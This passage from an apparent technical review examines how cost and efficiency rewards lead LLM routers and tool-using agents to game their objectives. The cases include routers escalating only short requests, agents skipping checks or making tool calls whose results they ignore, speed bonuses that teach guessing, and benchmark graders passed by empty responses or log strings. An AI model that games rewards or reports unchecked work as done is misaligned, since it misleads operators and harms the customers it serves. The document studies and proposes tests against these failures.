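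The baseline for each setting is a router that ignores the request. It sends each one to Claude Opus 5 with a fixed probability and otherwise to the much cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash. Changing the probability changes the average cost, so every commercial router can be compared with a random router that costs the same. OpenRouter's medium setting, for example, answered 76.1% of requests correctly at $42.95 per thousand, while the random router would answer about 81.6% correctly at the same cost.

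All 14 settings scored 1.0 to 10.5 points below the random router. The gap was within statistical noise only for vLLM's Semantic Router, which the researchers had fitted on their own training data. Some routers did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the researchers also ran a comparison that limited the random router to models available to the commercial one. In that comparison, five settings were within noise of the random router and the other nine were still worse.

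The routers barely responded to difficulty. Wang and colleagues measured how often the harder of two requests went to the stronger model, on a scale from −1 (never) to +1 (always). No setting scored above 0.18. In five settings, requests with longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, even though these requests were generally harder. Most routers also sent nearly all the requests from a given benchmark to one model, regardless of how hard each request was.

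This poor performance is weak evidence of gaming because the researchers do not know how the companies trained their routers. OpenRouter's router picks the models its users call most for a type of task, so it may have no accuracy score to game.

The set of models probably explains most of the gap. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, while most of the commercial routers spread requests over many models that were worse value. Routing skill hardly matters with a pair that good. Wang and colleagues built a difficulty-based router for the same two models, but neither it nor an ideal router that knew the true difficulty of every request beat random choice. They conclude that when a router loses to random routing, the cause is more likely a poor set of models than a poor way of choosing between them.

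The study also has limits that matter to a buyer. It uses single English requests from benchmarks, which may not resemble a company's traffic. It uses only one answer from each model per request, although a model's success can vary between attempts.

### Accuracy hacking

"Accuracy hacking" is the name Wang and colleagues give to calling the stronger model where it is cheapest to do so. Every correct answer adds the same amount to accuracy, but a long answer costs far more than a short one. At the invented prices used earlier, with λ at 10 per dollar and 600 tokens in the request, the gain needed to justify the frontier model depends heavily on the length of the answer:

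| Tokens in the answer | Extra cost of the frontier model | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 cents | 4 points |
| 400 | 1.44 cents | 14.4 points |
| 4,000 | 11.8 cents | 118 points |

No gain can reach 118 points, so the router should keep the longest requests on the small model even if the small model is certain to fail and the frontier model is certain to succeed.

The effect is large in real data. Wang and colleagues reached 59.5% accuracy at $1.03 per thousand requests by escalating only the 20% of requests with the shortest answers. This was 1.6 points less accurate than escalating the hardest 20%, but it cost only 1.5% as much. When the cheap model in the pair was much weaker, the ideal router, which escalates the hardest requests first, scored 6.4 points below random routing at $40 per thousand requests, because the hardest requests also tended to be the longest.

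Some designs encourage this directly. CARROT, a published router, predicts both the quality and the length of each model's answer and penalises long answers from expensive models. With a high λ, a router of this kind will probably favour short requests when choosing which to escalate. That may explain why some commercial routers favour them, but the study cannot confirm that those routers use such a rule.

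The proposed remedy is an evaluation that charges every answer at its model's average cost, so a router gains nothing by escalating requests with short answers. The evaluation also separates out the requests that at least half of the models fail, about a quarter of the total, and measures how often the router escalates them. It measures accuracy and cost as usual on the remaining, easier requests.

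Both parts are open to objection. The operator pays for actual tokens, so a router that finds more correct answers for the same bill is useful if all correct answers are worth the same. The escalation rate measures the router's choices rather than the answers users receive. On the hard requests, Opus 5 beat Gemini 3.7 Flash by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6, so a router could escalate considerably more often without detectably improving its answers.

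Accuracy hacking is best classed as a correct optimum of an objective that values every request equally. It becomes proxy gaming when the operator values long requests more than short ones. A firm that uses one router for trivia questions and contract reviews would probably prefer to send the contracts to the strong model, but the router scores higher by sending it the trivia questions.

### Collapse onto one model

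Routing collapse occurs when a router sends nearly all requests to one model or a small group of models. Garg and Sagtani (2026) studied a clear case in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, using four models of increasing size from Google's Gemma 4 family. A language model graded the answers, and each request's label was the smallest model that earned full marks. Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on 12,000 instruction-following requests to predict that label and tested them on another 3,000.

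The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the test requests. All three routers had an accuracy within about a tenth of a point of that figure because they chose the smallest model almost every time. Garg and Sagtani count 621 errors in which the router picked too weak a model and only 1 in which it picked a stronger model than necessary.

Shuffling the training labels, which destroys any connection between a request and the model it needs, left accuracy at 79.3%. Replacing the description of each request with random numbers made no difference either. The routers had learned how common each label was and almost nothing about individual requests.

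The training loss in this study contains no cost term, so a cost penalty in the loss does not explain the lopsided error count of 621 to 1. The loss penalizes all wrong labels equally, and if the available information reveals little about a request, always predicting the most common label produces the fewest errors. That can be a bad policy even for an operator who cares about cost. Suppose a frontier model would answer every request correctly and the small model 79.3% of them. At the earlier prices and λ = 10, sending everything to the small model scores 0.793 − 0.006 = 0.787, while sending everything to the frontier model scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

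Changing the loss helps only a little. When Garg and Sagtani gave rare labels as much total weight as the common one, the router began to use all four models, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. Its average accuracy across the four labels was 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. This 6-point margin suggests that poor prediction is still the main problem, although Garg and Sagtani take the result as proof that the task is learnable.

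Faulty grades can make the collapse worse. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised accuracy by 28.9 points according to the answer key but by only 15.9 according to the grader. The grader therefore captured about 55% of the benefit, which would raise the threshold for escalation from 14.4 points to about 26. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the grader instead overstated the gain, reporting 50.7 points when the answer key gave 40.4. Garg and Sagtani say the MMLU errors made the collapse worse. That cannot be true of these three routers, which were trained only on instruction-following requests, though it could happen to a router trained on MMLU.

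Routers can also learn to favour models with high average accuracy. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, mainly without penalising cost. The routers favoured these models even on hard requests where the correct answers were spread more evenly across the models. The best routers fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of an ideal router that always picks a model with a correct answer. More than ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn how good each model is overall, and that they may need to see part of a model's answer to do better.

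The two directions of collapse have the same cause. A router that cannot tell requests apart does best by sending them all to one model, and the objective determines which one. Labels that name the cheapest adequate model favour the small model, while a pure accuracy score favours the strongest. Adding a heavy cost weight shifts the choice back towards cheaper models. In *Router-R1*, raising the cost weight α from 0 to 0.9 cut spending on outside models by 96%. Models can also show a bias without any training as routers. When Qian and colleagues used two small open models this way, more than 75% of the calls they made to other models went to GPT-5.

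Retraining the router on its own logs may also perpetuate collapse. Each logged request has an answer from only one model, so the logs do not show what a stronger model would have done. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues (2025) that corrects for how past routing selected the data. Such a correction needs some similar requests that went to the stronger model, but a fully collapsed router sends it none.

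### Large savings with no measured loss

Learned routing can also save a lot of money with little measured loss of accuracy. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, the middle version of xRouter answered 83% correctly at 0.32 cents per question. GPT-5 in the same role, free to answer directly or call other models, reached 84% at 2.87 cents. Qian and colleagues present this as evidence that training a router is worthwhile.

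However, the comparison with GPT-5 overstates the benefit of the training. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model with no training as a router, answered 82% correctly at a cost of 0.18 cents. Most of the saving on this benchmark therefore comes from not using GPT-5 for everything, which a developer could have done without reinforcement learning.

These results count as legitimate savings on what the benchmarks measure, mainly final answers in mathematics, code and reasoning. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not capture user satisfaction or long-term reliability. They also say that users care more about cost on some tasks than on others, which a simple combination of performance and cost does not reflect. A router could therefore maintain its accuracy on Olympiad Bench while balancing cost and performance badly on a customer's tax question, and these tests would not detect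 it.

### Requests where an error is dangerous

None of the scores described above gives extra weight to errors that could hurt someone. In the commercial-router study, a wrong answer to a medical question counts as much as a wrong answer to a trivia question in the same category. The xRouter tests leave out medicine.

Garg and Sagtani give the most direct example of a safety-sensitive request going to a weak model. Their router sent a question about supplements for a five-day-old breastfed boy to the smallest model, which answered "rickets," the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

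One example cannot show how often this happens, but the wider MedQA results suggest how much harm a collapsed router could do. Scored against the answer key, the smallest model got 42.9% of questions right and the largest got 83.3%. A router that sends nearly everything to the smallest model would give about 40 more wrong answers per hundred medical questions than the largest model. These figures do not show how a commercial router treats patients' messages, because MedQA contains exam questions and these routers had seen none of them in training. The failure is a prediction error, since training did not penalise cost.

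Garg and Sagtani suggest using a separate classifier to recognise medical questions and send them to the second-largest model by default. That model answered 78.4% of MedQA correctly, with a median response time of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the smallest model. This default bypasses the learned router, but it protects only the requests that the classifier recognises. The operator also has to measure accuracy on medical requests separately, since a drop there would barely change overall accuracy.

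## Shortcuts learned in tool use

Like a router, an agent that calls tools can skip a check, but it can also run the check and ignore the result. Counting tool calls detects only the first failure. The evidence is better than for routers, because in several cases researchers changed only the reward and saw the behaviour change.

### A perfect score for making no call

In *S1-VL* (2026), the research group ScienceOne AI trained a model to answer questions about scientific images. The model can write short programs that crop, enlarge or sharpen part of an image, and can look at the result before it answers. A crop is a check, because it can reveal that the model misread a small label at first glance. The first version of the reward was

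0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool efficiency

Tool efficiency was 1 for zero or one call and fell with further calls. A language model judge scored consistency by assessing whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the model being trained had cropped the image, whether the last crop showed enough to answer the question. Under this reward, the model being trained learned never to call the tool.

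The efficiency score alone cannot explain this, since it treats no call and one call alike. ScienceOne AI point out that a crop had to pass an extra test that answers without a crop did not face. If consistency is the average of the two judgements, the reasoning always passes, and the judge rejects half of the crops early in training, a call lowers the reward by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 on average. The call then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points, even though the reward contains no penalty for a first call.

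ScienceOne AI then gave a score of 0 for making no call and added a bonus for using the tool at all:

0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × tool efficiency + 0.1 × bonus

The efficiency term is now 1 for one call and falls to 0 at eight calls, the maximum. The bonus term is 1 if the model makes at least one call. Together, these two terms add 0.2 for one call and 0.1 for eight. A badly formatted response scores −1 regardless of its content. ScienceOne AI reports that training became more stable and that the model no longer collapsed into avoiding the tool.

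The new reward gives credit for a tool call whether or not the question needs one. In the same example, a crop adds 0.2 and subtracts 0.075, so it raises the expected score unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. According to the paper's text, a wrong answer receives no reward, which would shrink this margin but not remove it. The crop judgement gives the model some reason to crop the right region, but none to leave a simple image uncropped.

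ScienceOne AI supports its account of the collapse with reward curves but gives no benchmark score for the model that had stopped calling tools, so we don't know how much the collapse reduced accuracy. The final model answered 91.4% of questions correctly on a test with high-resolution images, compared with 86.4% for a version that skipped this stage of training. A model that never cropped images would probably have missed much of that gain.

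### Rewarding completeness, economy or both

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, ran a cleaner experiment, in which they changed the reward and kept the starting model, the data and the training settings the same. Each task breaks down into n sub-questions with known answers. If the agent solves s of them using c tool calls, its recall is s/n and its precision is s/c. Tian and colleagues trained one agent on recall, one on precision and one on the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two and simplifies to

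F1 = 2s / (n + c)

For a task with four sub-questions, the three rewards rank the same behaviour very differently.

| What the agent does | Solved | Calls | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one reliable call and stops | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Makes one call per sub-question | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves everything with 4 wasted calls | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
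| Solves everything with 16 wasted calls | 4 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A model rewarded only for recall has no reason to stop, and the number of turns per task did grow rapidly until training broke down. Rewarding only precision removes the reason to continue after the first success, and the number of turns did drop sharply. Training broke down in that case too, though later. With F1 as the reward, the number of turns stayed stable.

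The formula explains the stability. Suppose one more call has probability g of solving another sub-question. Under recall, the call raises the expected score whenever g is above zero. Under precision, it does so only if g exceeds the current precision, which is impossible if every call so far has succeeded. Under F1, g must exceed half the current score. An agent that has solved one of four sub-questions with one call scores 0.40, so any further call with more than a 20% chance of success raises its expected score.

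This protection covers only calls that solve a listed sub-question. If an agent solves all four sub-questions with four calls and then makes a fifth to confirm the result, its F1 score falls from 1.00 to 0.89. For the account agent, opening the customer's record would count as a wasted call unless the developer had listed "confirm that this is the right customer" as a sub-question.

### Penalties that arrive too early

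A penalty on tool calls can also teach an agent to avoid tools before it can learn when they help. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Learning When Not to Act* about OTC, a 2025 method whose reward combines correctness with making few tool calls. They acknowledge that OTC reduces calls while keeping performance competitive, but warn that a strong penalty early in training may discourage the agent from exploring tools. This is plausible, because training reveals little about a call the agent rarely makes. However, Chen and colleagues did not include OTC in their experiments, so they did not test this concern about it.

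Their own method ties the penalty to difficulty. The agent attempts each question 16 times, and at least two of those attempts must do without tools. Difficulty, d, is the share of attempts that fail. A correct answer then earns its normal reward multiplied by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)

Extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An attempt that uses no tools is not penalized. With β at 1, as in the main experiments, a correct answer with two extra calls keeps 24% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, but 89% if only two succeed. An agent that still fails most questions therefore loses little reward for trying tools.

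When Chen and colleagues varied β, the curves stayed close together for roughly the first 25 training steps, as this design predicts. Later, a moderate penalty improved performance, and very large penalties reduced it. They did not compare the method with an otherwise identical method that ignores difficulty, so the experiments do not show how much the adjustment contributes.

The method also assumes that a question most attempts get right needs no tools, which suits arithmetic better than account changes. Most requests in the check-relevant slice end well without a lookup, so d is 0 and the lighter penalty for hard questions does not apply. A single lookup then keeps only e^(−1), or 37%, of the reward. The lookup lowers the reward by 0.63 on 96.4% of these requests and raises it by at most 1 on the 3.6% where it prevents an error. Training would therefore remove the lookup even if the grader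 caught every wrong change.

### A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds

The most informative test of a speed reward comes from Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They trained a small model on computer-security tasks whose outcome a program can verify. A round is one response from the model together with the tool calls it makes, and the agent has up to 20 rounds. Success earns 1 and failure −1. Normann and colleagues compared this plain reward with versions that add one or both of two terms, each paid only on success:

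round bonus = 1 − rounds used / 20

latency term = 0.1 × (1 − time used / 540 seconds)

All versions started from the same model, which solved 76% of held-out tasks within 20 rounds. These tasks came from the same generators as the training tasks but differed in details such as names and file locations. The researchers trained each version for 1,000 steps and tested it with 100 runs every 100 steps.

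| Reward | Success at the selected checkpoint | Success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88% | 83% |
| Outcome and round bonus | 90% | 75% |
| Outcome and latency term | 90% | 87% |
| Outcome and both terms | 87% | 79% |

(Success within 20 rounds on held-out tasks. The selected checkpoints fall between steps 200 and 400.)

At step 1,000, success was 8 percentage points lower with the round bonus than without it: 75% against 83% without the latency term, and 79% against 87% with the latency term. Success on the training tasks stayed high throughout, so an operator who watched only those tasks would have missed the decline.

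Held-out success also fell with the plain reward, dropping 5 points from the selected checkpoint compared with 15 points with the round bonus. About a third of the larger drop would therefore probably have happened without the bonus. Normann and colleagues attribute the general decline to overfitting, meaning that the agent fits the details of its training tasks too closely. Both drops also look larger than they are, because the researchers picked the checkpoints partly for their high scores on the same tasks.

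The comparison at step 1,000 is fairer but noisy. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so either 8-point gap alone has a margin of error of 10 or 11 points. Averaging the two gives a gap of 8 points with a margin of just under 8, so the effect is barely statistically significant. The paper also reports one training run per reward, and a second might have given a different result. The bonus probably did harm, but the estimate of 8 points is rough.

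Normann and colleagues call it plausible that the bonus taught a shortcut. Both versions with the bonus often tried a familiar solution in the first round, before seeing any evidence that it would fit. This saves the rounds otherwise spent looking around. The guesses evidently succeeded often enough on the training tasks, but unfamiliar tasks required the agent to look around first. In the terms used earlier, looking around had a low measured share because skipping it was seldom penalized on the training tasks.

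The size of the bonus matters as well. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in ten rounds. If it can finish in five, its bonus on success rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and its average reward increases as long as its success rate falls by less than about 8 points, to no lower than about 82%. The latency term is worth at most a tenth as much, so halving the time from 270 to 135 seconds would offset a loss of only about one point. The experiment does not show that counting rounds is worse than measuring time, because the two terms differ tenfold in size and the researchers did not try other weights.

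At the selected checkpoints, the agent with the round bonus solved 80% of tasks within five rounds, compared with 50% for the plain reward and 67% for the latency term. So an operator with a strict limit of five rounds might reasonably prefer the bonus and stop training early.

### Reasoning steps as checks

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that text checks earlier steps. Developers often penalise length, which discourages these checks, just as penalising lookups discourages lookups.

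Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a small reasoning model under several such penalties and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. A penalty on total answer length cut the average by more than 56%, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 3.9 points.

Their alternative divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, the training program measures how probable the model finds the correct answer, and it rewards steps that raise this probability above its previous best. If a correct response is longer than the median correct response to the same question, the program also computes a total penalty in proportion to the excess. It divides that penalty among the steps, giving each step a share proportional to

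e^(−gain / τ)

where the gain is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer and τ controls how sharply the shares differ. Steps that made no progress carry most of the penalty.

| Training | MATH-500 | Average of five sets | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole answer | 79.5% | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress reward, no length penalty | 85.7% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
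| Progress reward, fixed charge per step | 83.7% | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Progress reward, penalty spread evenly | 86.4% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Progress reward, penalty weighted by step | 86.5% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Average accuracy over the five sets rose by 0.9 points, so the whole-answer penalty did less damage than the MATH-500 result suggests. Li and colleagues think the penalty removed necessary steps along with redundant ones. That fits the decline on MATH-500, but the gains elsewhere mean that either much of the deleted text was unnecessary or the rest of the training made up for its loss.

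The stepwise version produced shorter reasoning and was more accurate, but the table shows that most of the accuracy gain came from the progress reward. With that reward and no length penalty, average accuracy was already 52.5%. Weighting the penalty by step shortened the reasoning by another quarter compared with spreading it evenly, but average accuracy was 53.4% either way. Of the penalties, a fixed one for every step reduced accuracy on difficult problems the most. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 32.5% with no penalty to 25.2%.

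The weighting works poorly for reasoning steps that serve as checks. A step that confirms a correct result barely changes the probability of the answer, so it counts as no progress. With τ = 1, if one step has a gain of 1 and a verification step has a gain of 0, the verification step receives 73% of the penalty. A verification step is protected only when it corrects an error. If such corrections are as rare as the requests on which a lookup matters, training will usually penalize the step as waste.

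### Calls that do not inform the answer

Rewarding tool use can produce calls that serve only to earn the reward. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The paper studies agents that research a question by searching the web, document collections and other sources. Developers typically train such agents with one reward for correctly formatted calls and another for a correct final answer. An agent can earn both by making a well-formed search, ignoring the results, and answering correctly from what it learned in training.

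Under the causal definition, an agent is hacking its tool calls if it earns a high reward but its reasoning and actions do not depend on what the tools return. To test this, an evaluator can change the returned content in a way that should change the answer and see whether it does. If the account agent opens a record that now shows a three-month notice period and still cancels the subscription at once, the lookup did not affect its decision. A count of lookups would show 100,000 out of 100,000, but the company would have the same 400 wrong changes as with no lookups. Similarly, when an agent publishes outdated validation evidence, the recorded check no longer supports its result.

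Ma and colleagues describe another symptom, in which the agent relies on one or a few tools and stops adapting its choice to the question. They measure this by the entropy of tool use, which is 1 when the agent spreads its calls evenly over all the tools and 0 when it always uses the same one. With four tools, an agent that makes 97% of its calls to one and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.12. The tool-use entropy of DeepResearcher, an earlier research agent, fell during training. Low entropy is only a warning sign, since one tool may be the best choice for most questions.

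Their remedy gives every piece of retrieved evidence an identifier. Before it reasons further, the agent must state whether the last result was helpful and, if so, cite the pieces it will use. A step scores +1 if the statement has the right form, the verdict and the citations agree, and the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. If this were the only score, an agent could easily game it by declaring every result helpful and citing the first item.

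A second reward therefore tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. When the agent has called a result helpful, the training program degrades the evidence and measures the probability that the agent would still call it helpful. The reward is the drop in that probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives 0.7 and no change gives zero. A further reward checks that the final answer agrees with the evidence, since an agent could give sensible verdicts and still ignore them when it answers. Ma and colleagues limit this method to retrieval because, they argue, the output of a calculator or a program feeds directly into the answer, which makes failures easier to see.

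### Tools called on the wrong cue

A tool call can inform the answer even when the model made it for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues show that a small model trained with tools runs Python or a web search for elementary arithmetic and simple general knowledge questions. These calls waste money and suggest that the model has not learned which questions need a tool.

Training data can teach a model to call tools it doesn't need. ScienceOne AI normally removes image operations from training examples in which cropping contributed nothing, so that the model also sees questions it can answer by reasoning alone. When those operations were left in, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 51.4% on a medical benchmark and from 42.5% to 34.7% on a galaxy-classification benchmark. The model called tools unnecessarily, and it cropped less precisely when cropping was useful. Tian and colleagues saw a related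 effect in tool choice. Agents trained with only the tools each task required did worst, because they never had to reject a tool. Adding random tools from other domains helped, and adding tools that ranged in similarity to the right ones helped most.

An agent can learn to call a tool in response to the wrong cue, even one as small as a phrase in the prompt. *Spurious Tool Use*, a study of prompt cues that trigger tools, puts the threshold for this effect at a correlation of about 80%. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 of the account agent's 100,000 training requests mention a "contract", and 8,000 of those are in the check-relevant slice. The other 2,000 slice requests are scattered among the remaining 90,000. Even with a perfect grader, the agent does best by looking up the record only when the word appears. This rule prevents 288 of the 360 avoidable errors and is a sensible way to limit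 lookups on this traffic. But if the company starts calling its contracts "plans" and only 2,000 slice requests still contain the old word, the same rule prevents only 72 errors.

*Spurious Tool Use* proposes a tool-necessity reward, which makes the incentive depend on whether the task needs the tool. Estimating that need requires attempts at the same request with and without the tool. Chen and colleagues, for example, force tool-free attempts into each group. The grader's accuracy limits how accurate the estimate can be.

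### When charging for calls helps

Penalizing tool calls can reduce their number without lowering accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed their penalty, a model with 7 billion parameters made 3.49 calls per question instead of 1.99 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 54.1 to 51.2, perhaps because irrelevant results from the extra searches distracted the model. On a mathematics benchmark, the number of calls barely changed, but accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%.

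In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, the version with only the small latency term finished highest, at 87%. Its 4-point lead over the plain reward is well within the noise, but the term shows no sign of harm. An economy term also does not necessarily reduce the number of steps. Tian and colleagues' reinforcement learning with the F1 reward raised their smaller model's score on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark from 48.5% to 58.1%, while the average number of steps per sub-task went from 3.1 to 3.2.

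*Synthesize and Reward* reports a larger effect from a penalty that, unlike an ordinary lookup penalty, applies only to calls beyond those a task needs. Removing it lowered the score by about 9 points. If the account agent were allowed one lookup per request without penalty, it would gain nothing by skipping the lookup, and even a grader that detected only one wrong change in five would give it a reason to open the record. The developer has to set the allowance high enough, because an agent limited to one would receive the full penalty for a second lookup that it needed to tell apart two customers with the same name.

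## Building an evaluation the training process cannot reach

A free lookup allowance might stop the account agent from skipping lookups, or the agent might skip some other check instead. To find out, the company needs a test that it did not use to set the allowance. It writes down the outcomes it wants, lists the checks that protect them, and, for each check, constructs cases in which that check matters.

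### Outcomes and the checks that protect them

An outcome here is a statement of what the company's records should contain once the agent has finished. After a cancellation, for example, the right subscription should end on the right date, and no other record should have changed. "The agent opened the record" does not count as an outcome, because an agent can open a record and then ignore it.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) expresses outcomes as postconditions, true-or-false tests on the state of the world after an action. Its invoice test checks that the database row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. A test that checked only for the row would pass an invoice with the wrong amount. Software cannot infer these conditions from a tool's interface, so someone who knows the business has to write them for each kind of task.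 *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate web pages, also lists near misses for every task, and some of its tasks count as complete only after the agent presses a button such as Save.

The next step is to list every check the system can skip and the failure that each one prevents. The operator should compile this list from the system's tools and permissions, because a check with a measured share of zero leaves no mark on the training score. For the account agent and a router that serves the same company, the list might begin like this:

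| Check | Failure it prevents | Faulted case | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the customer's record | Change to the wrong account | Two customers share the name in the request | Only one customer has that name |
| Read the contract | Cancellation on the wrong date | The contract has a notice period | The contract can end at once |
| Re-read the record after a change | A change that never took effect | The database reports success but saves nothing | The database saves the change |
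| Call a stronger model | A wrong answer from the small model | Only the stronger model answers correctly | Both models answer correctly |

Checks that come after an action are easy to forget. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a booking and never re-read it to confirm the change. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the database ended in the right state. In a live system, a write can fail silently, and the same agent could then tell a customer that the booking was cancelled when it was not.

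### Matched pairs

The last two columns of the table describe matched pairs. The check changes which action is right in the faulted case but not in its twin. The two cases should otherwise be as alike as possible, so that a difference in results comes from the fault and not from something else, such as a longer request.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum et al., 2026) uses such pairs in a simulated company. In one task, the agent summarises a support ticket on which the customer has written that the company already approved a 20% credit, but a linked record shows that staff decided the customer was not eligible. In the paired version, staff did approve the credit. An agent that believes the customer's comment fails the first version, and an agent that never reports a credit fails the second.

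Designers can also make pairs from recorded runs. *AgentCheck* (2026) records the responses of an agent's tools, then replays the run with exactly one response changed. This takes few resources and isolates the fault well, but if the agent made no lookup, the recording has no lookup response to change. To test for skipped checks, designers therefore have to plant the fault in the underlying data or tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) does this with real files, databases and servers, and gives every task a path to recovery so that failures come from the agent's behaviour rather than from an impossible task.

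If a pair's two cases differ only inside the customer's record, no agent can tell them apart before opening it, so the pair tests whether the agent looks and uses what it finds, but not whether it chooses well when to look. Testing that choice requires a clue in the request, such as a mention of a business plan in the faulted case and a monthly plan in the twin. The clues must vary from pair to pair, because otherwise the agent can pass by recognising a feature that all the planted faults share.

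### Labelling when a check is needed

The designer of the account cases knows which ones need a lookup, since no model can tell which of two customers with the same name sent a request. Whether a task needs a calculator or a stronger model depends on what the system can do alone. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by forcing a model to answer without tools and labeling the task as needing a tool if the answer is wrong.

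*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares runs that never use a tool with runs that always do, which also reveals calls that do harm. Of 150 cases that a model handled well alone, 48 had worse results with the tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) sorts cases by whether the model needed the tool and whether the model called it. Skipped checks are the cases where the model needed the tool but did not call it.

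These labels require extra runs and go out of date when the model changes. A case can also be mislabeled because of one lucky answer, so a careful evaluator runs the model without the tool more than once. Sun and colleagues avoid most of these problems in their hardest factual tasks by asking about invented people and events, which no model could have learned about in training.

### Two hundred faults and two hundred twins

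Suppose the company writes 200 pairs for the lookup. Planting the faults saves a lot of work. Only 400 of every 100,000 live requests would go wrong without a lookup, so a random sample would need about 50,000 requests to contain 200 such cases.

| What the agent does | Lookups | Faulted cases right | Clean twins right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always looks up | 400 | 180 | 200 | 95% |
| Never looks up | 0 | 0 | 200 | 50% |
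| Looks up at random, half the time | 200 | 90 | 200 | 72.5% |
| Looks up in 190 faulted cases and 50 twins | 240 | 171 | 200 | 92.75% |
| Never changes any account | 0 | 200 | 0 | 50% |

(The last row assumes that the right outcome in every faulted case is to leave the account alone.)

An agent that never looks up scores 50% only because half the cases have a fault. If one case in ten had a fault, the same agent would score 90%, and on live traffic it would score 99.6%. It scores zero on the cases with faults whatever the mix. An agent that never changes an account also scores 50%, although it fails in the opposite way and needs a different repair. The company can see these differences only if it reports the scores for the two halves separately.

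Published benchmarks have the same problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because the correct outcome in those tasks is no change. In the tests by Sadon and colleagues, Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, but it completed only 30 of 123 runs correctly. GPT-6 Astra, also among the four, completed 88.

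Separate scores also show where making fewer tool calls reduces accuracy. When Sun and colleagues told the small model Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive, it lost about 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks, and about 42 on hard tasks where it needed the tools, for each call per task that it avoided. The effect varies by model. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B lost only half a point on hard tasks.

A selective agent should catch nearly as many faults as one that always looks up, and it must catch more than random lookups would with the same number of lookups. On this test, half of random lookups fall on faulted cases and 90% of those prevent the error, so 240 random lookups catch 108 faults. The selective agent in the table catches 171 with the same number. It looks up 95% of faulted cases and 25% of twins, and the difference of 70 points measures how well it selects. An agent that always looks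 up has a difference of zero even though it catches more faults, so the difference cannot replace the count of faults caught.

The company can use these rates to make a rough estimate of the loss from wrong changes and lookups in live use, measured in wrong changes. The selective agent gets 29 of 200 faults wrong, which would mean 58 wrong changes per 100,000 requests. If it also looked up records on 25% of ordinary requests, it would make about 25,300 lookups, equivalent to 253 wrong changes. The total would be 311, compared with 400 for never looking up and 1,040 for always looking up. The estimate of 311 is probably too high, because the twins resemble faults more closely than ordinary requests do.

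Scripted versions of the simple policies can test the evaluation before any trained agent takes it. If a script that never looks anything up passes some of the faulted cases, those cases can be solved without a lookup. If a script that always looks up and uses what it finds fails a twin, the twin or its grader probably has a mistake. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend using an automatic solver to show that each task works as intended.

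### Why the grader should read the final state

A log can show that an agent made a call even if the call had no effect. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found an extreme case in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent tries to write to a record, the benchmark replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code performs the write. The grader then treats that message as evidence of success. MedAgentBench can therefore test whether an agent composes the right request, but an agent that re-read the record would find it unchanged.

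Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack websites. One type of attack works by making the database pause, and the grader checked for it by searching the log for the pause command. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran the command. This fault inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

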